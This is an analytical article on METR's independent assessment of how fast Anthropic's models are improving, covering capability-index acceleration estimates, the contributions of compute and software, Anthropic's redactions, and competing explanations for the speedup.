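METR's team began its work at Anthropic on August 12 and finished on October 29, with a combined effort equal to about 2.5 full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. According to the description Zvi quotes, METR's access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas of the company's work, headcount, and past measurements of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

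Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, so METR could place models that Anthropic never sold on the same timeline as the public ones.

The assessment was independent, with some qualifications. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

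### Twice the earlier rate

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic estimated 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer unreleased models, which METR included. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

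The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption probably matters so much because the newest models solve most of the tasks. The measured distance between two strong models then depends heavily on how much harder the few remaining tasks are, which is difficult to infer from the scores.

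The estimate also fell, to 1.4x, when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. The main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier scores and so exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look smaller by comparison.

METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about broader work. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, or underestimated it if the index did not capture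 improvements in practical usefulness.

### What steady compute growth still contributes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute could still account for a substantial part of the gap between one model and the next. If Anthropic multiplied its training compute by the same factor every year, compute would add about the same number of points every year, without accelerating progress.

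A calculation with partly assumed numbers shows the difference. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15.5 AECI points a year, so 1.9 times that rate is about 29.5. The calculation assumes that the company's training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year throughout, like that of the industry's largest training runs, and that a tenfold increase adds 8.6 points, as in the Mythos Preview calculation. On those assumptions, compute adds 8.6 × log₁₀(4.2), or 5.4 points a year, in both periods.

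| Points gained per year | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 15.5 | 29.5 |
| Training compute | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Software, broad sense | 10.1 | 24.1 |

Compute's share of the gain falls from 35% to 18%, but compute still contributes as many points as before. Software progress has to speed up by a factor of 2.4, more than the overall 1.9, because it supplies the whole increase. If Anthropic's compute grew 10-fold a year instead, compute would account for 29% of the recent gain.

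Converting these points into compute-equivalent gains gives much less believable figures. At the same slope, the software gain rises from about 15-fold to more than 600-fold a year. With METR's alternative estimate of 1.4x, the recent gain would be about 80-fold. The slope was estimated from small Llama models and probably does not hold this far beyond them. Some of the improvement may also have no sensible compute equivalent. A doubling in the rate of progress on an index is therefore weak evidence about the total software gain, and still weaker evidence about the unexplained remainder.

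The calculation also assumes that the same growth in compute always adds the same number of points. If Anthropic adopted a method whose benefit grows steeply with scale, the same yearly growth in compute would start to add more points. Part of the acceleration in points would then depend on compute, even though compute growth had not accelerated.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. As a result, the public version does not break down Anthropic's progress into compute, data and algorithms, or give separate figures for the stages of training.

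An outsider would need those numbers to calculate the unexplained remainder. METR saw past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency, and improvements in how fully Anthropic uses its chips, so it may have a fair idea of how much the known changes explain. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it.

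Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show competitors how to go faster. This implies Anthropic knows of specific improvements that its competitors could copy. It supports the idea that unpublished methods account for some of what outsiders cannot explain, but does not show how much.

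The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic document differed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. From one of its indicators, METR calculated 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

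### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress as of October 2026. If the rate of progress doubled, 80% of that on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for all other causes. METR thinks those causes played a larger part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the role of AI, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

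The interviews suggest how AI might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. This would help most with small improvements, since finding one usually means testing many ideas that fail. METR estimated that each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun took about 16 hours of work. If AI does most of the programming, a company can look for gains that were once too small to be worth the time. Another person at Anthropic, however, thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup.

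Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which the Indian Express notes was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a person can work faster without speeding up the whole company by the same factor. An earlier Anthropic survey had a small sample and imprecise questions, which METR (2026) criticized in a May review. The review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

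Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). He presents this as his own opinion and says that some of his colleagues disagree.

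The LessWrong post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* gives a lower estimate, a low-confidence guess that AI assistance is equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times as fast. A commenter's guess was similar. The post's guess predates METR's assessment and the latest internal models, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

AI assistance can explain why Anthropic found more improvements in a year, but the improvements themselves still have to be in the architecture, the data, the training recipe or post-training. Even if METR's 80% is exactly right, it doesn't show what Anthropic changed in its models. METR was told that AI mostly assists human researchers, and Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

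### Compute for experiments

Besides the compute that trains a model, developers use large amounts for experiments, most of which never lead to a released product. This experiment compute may deserve some of the credit that METR gives to AI. A simple formula of a kind that economists use, with illustrative exponents, shows how much is at stake:

research output = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

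Labor here includes the extra work that AI makes possible. If a company doubles both labor and compute, research output doubles, with labor contributing 55% of the increase and compute 45% on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and experiment compute for 36% (0.45 × 80%). Other causes account for the remaining 20%.

This split depends on how much each input grew as well as on the exponents, which measure how strongly research output responds to each input. Labor and compute divide the credit 55 to 45 only if both grew by the same factor. In the following calculation, the rate of progress doubles and the two inputs together still account for 80% of the increase, or a factor of 1.74.

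| Increase in labor from AI | Increase in experiment compute | Credit to AI | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 2.0x | 35% | 45% |
| 1.74x | 1.74x | 44% | 36% |
| 2x | 1.47x | 55% | 25% |
| 2.74x | None | 80% | 0% |

At the outside guess of 1.55x, compute would account for a larger share than AI, while at a figure above 2x, like Kwa's, compute would account for less than 25%. Kwa's figure may be too high for this purpose because he compares current output with the years before 2025, whereas METR's baseline runs until October 2025, when AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers. The 12x from the staff polls does not fit the formula because it would raise research output almost 4-fold through labor alone, more than the highest rate METR considers likely.

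Anthropic also needed more than a year-on-year increase in experiment compute to explain an acceleration. The company had presumably been adding compute before October 2025 too, while its models improved at a fairly steady rate. That earlier growth may only have offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Experiment compute would have to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration, so the increases in the table are increases above the old trend. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on growing compute.

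METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since METR considers experiment compute separately as a possible bottleneck. It found no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. If researchers skipped experiments because programming took too long, labor was the scarcer input for at least some of their work, and the formula would understate AI's contribution.

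The formula also assumes that extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute, and vice versa. In practice, an experiment that AI has written in an hour may still wait days for chips. If neither input can easily replace the other, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them, because the extra experiments needed both. Another problem is that METR's remaining 20% covers causes other than AI. If it already includes growth in experiment compute, taking a share for compute out of the 80% subtracts that contribution twice.

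The compute used for experiments matters less for comparing two models than for forecasting. Suppose Anthropic runs a thousand experiments and finds a recipe that halves the training compute needed for a given score. The recipe is a software gain of 2x, no matter how much compute the search required. Experiment compute can help explain why software improved so quickly, but the improvement still counts as a gain from software rather than from training compute. Experiment compute matters more for forecasts because a company that stopped getting more chips might also find fewer software improvements. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker similarly assume that investment in compute is a source of better algorithms.

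### Did the reasoning speedup reach Anthropic late?

nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused the acceleration in the first place. In nostalgebraist's breakdown by developer, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, about a year apart and by a similar factor, and progressed at a roughly constant rate before and after. The industry-wide break of 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field, and Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI to begin with, which let it catch up and take the lead after its own break in late 2025.

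Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different explanation when large-scale reinforcement learning could account for both.

Some of METR's own findings fit this account. METR believes causes other than AI were important in late 2025, when the break occurred, and accepts that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Its lower estimate of 1.4x might also make sense if other developers' models had already gone through their acceleration, although METR prefers the two explanations based on how the scores behave.

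nostalgebraist's explanation also has to account for why the change came so late. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation therefore requires Anthropic to have started reasoning training early but expanded it much later. Given METR's confidence about training compute, a sudden increase in the total is unlikely to be the cause. Anthropic may still have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grew at its usual rate.

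Even the 2024 break has possible explanations other than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that models began using more compute to produce their answers at around the same time. A late shift at Anthropic could likewise have involved several related changes.

METR's account also has a difficulty. If the rate of progress had already nearly doubled by late 2025, and causes other than AI supplied much of the increase, those causes must have weakened considerably within a year. METR's 80% leaves them a factor of only 1.15 by October 2026. Some causes could fade that quickly, such as a burst of hiring or one unusually large model. The effect of reasoning training seems less likely to have faded, since OpenAI kept improving at its faster rate after 2024. METR's account is easier to accept if the acceleration has kept growing, and METR does report signs that some growth rates have risen further.

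The two explanations imply different trends. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, its scores should rise along a straight line from late 2025. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, and OpenAI, whose researchers also have strong coding agents, should show a second break. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change at Anthropic look more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview, but a lasting change fits both explanations. Both could also be partly right, because preparing tasks and automatic checks for reinforcement learning takes a lot of programming, which AI could have made faster.

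METR's next capability report, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on November 20. It evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research, so it cannot show how much those skills sped up work inside Anthropic. McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks." Separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiment compute would let readers test nostalgebraist's explanation and see how much experiments contributed. But those figures are close to the information McCandlish wants to keep from competitors.
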